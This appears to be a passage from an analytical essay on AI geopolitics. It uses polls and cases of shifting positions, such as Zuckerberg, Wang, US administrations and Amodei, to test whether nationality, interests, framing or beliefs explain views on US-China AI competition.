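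Surveys give this explanation some support. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national regulation, even though their government tells other countries that the United Nations should be at the centre of rule-making. They may have wanted their own government in charge, which is also what equal sovereignty means in practice. Trust also differs between countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. In several of them, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Pakistan, people trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly. Authors in Dhaka and Washington may therefore read the same Chinese offer very differently.

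But Americans disagree so much that it is hard to speak of one national view. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 people in May how they saw China. It subtracted the share who called China an ally or potential partner from the share who called it a rival or adversary.

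| Group | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Net hostility to China |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 43% | 42 points |
| Republicans | 54% | 62 points |
| Democrats | 34% | 24 points |
| Oldest group | 56% (65 and over) | 57 points (Silent Generation) |
| Youngest group | 26% (18 to 29) | 22 points (Generation Z) |

Young Americans are less than half as likely as old ones to consider leadership very important. Anyone who attributes this view to national culture would have to explain why the culture influenced older people and Republicans so much more than everyone else. Many Americans also doubt that the rivalry affects them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that 62 per cent thought their own lives would not get worse if China became more powerful than the United States.

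Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for staying ahead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll that made 2,702 registered voters choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China, and a majority preferred stricter rules. A year earlier, a poll by the same firm found majorities for keeping the American lead and slowing China down. Voters seem to want both stricter rules and an American lead, so a pollster can find majority support for the lead by asking about it alone, or for the rules by forcing a choice.

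Profession may divide people as much as country does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports how machine-learning researchers rated the importance of reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI, on a scale up to 3. Researchers with a first degree from China gave it 2.26 and those with one from Europe gave it 1.59, a gap of 0.67. The gap between the American public, at 2.52, and all the researchers, at 1.77, was slightly larger at 0.75. Respondents were asked whether companies and governments should carefully manage the risk, so a low score could mean that a researcher doubted they would manage it well. A high score, like that of the Chinese-educated researchers, is closer to wanting cooperation than to wanting victory.

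### When framing changes and nationality does not

Cases in which a government or person changes position are the sharpest test, because nationality stays fixed and cannot explain the change.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 while courting the Chinese government, according to Transformer. Two years later, after a privacy scandal, he warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He had the same nationality and ran the same company both times, but in 2016 Facebook had more to gain from Beijing, and by 2018 it had more to lose from Washington. This case therefore favours commercial interest as the explanation.

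Alexandr Wang changed his tone even faster. In January 2025 his company, Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to President Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". In March he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a crash programme to win superintelligence. His nationality, employer and beliefs are unlikely to have changed much in two months. But the advertisement spoke for a defence contractor to a new president, whereas the paper was for strategists and had two other authors. Audience and co-authors can evidently matter as much as any of the four explanations.

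The American government has also changed its approach. The Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because some officials thought the first country to reach AGI might gain irreversible dominance. Trump's advisers mostly doubted that AGI was near and wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a shift within one year from managing shared risks to competing over technology. Chinese and American researchers kept cooperating, and in March 2026 some met at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate advanced AI.

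Either beliefs or interests could explain this reversal, because both changed with the president. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. The Biden administration had drawn more on CSET and RAND. The reversal is evidence against national culture as the explanation, but it does not show whether beliefs or interests were responsible.

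Amodei's move from an entente of democracies in 2024 to support for a global pause in December 2026 is easier to interpret. His nationality and employer stayed the same. He had said he favored slowing down because his beliefs about AI's speed and dangers had changed. His account of his own motives is limited evidence, but it fits the timing, and a pause would greatly harm Anthropic's short-term interests.

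He did not change his mind about chip controls or about a pause by American companies alone. Loyalty to the United States would explain both positions, but so would Anthropic's interest in holding off its Chinese competitors, or a distrust of the Chinese government that an author in Paris or Nairobi could share.
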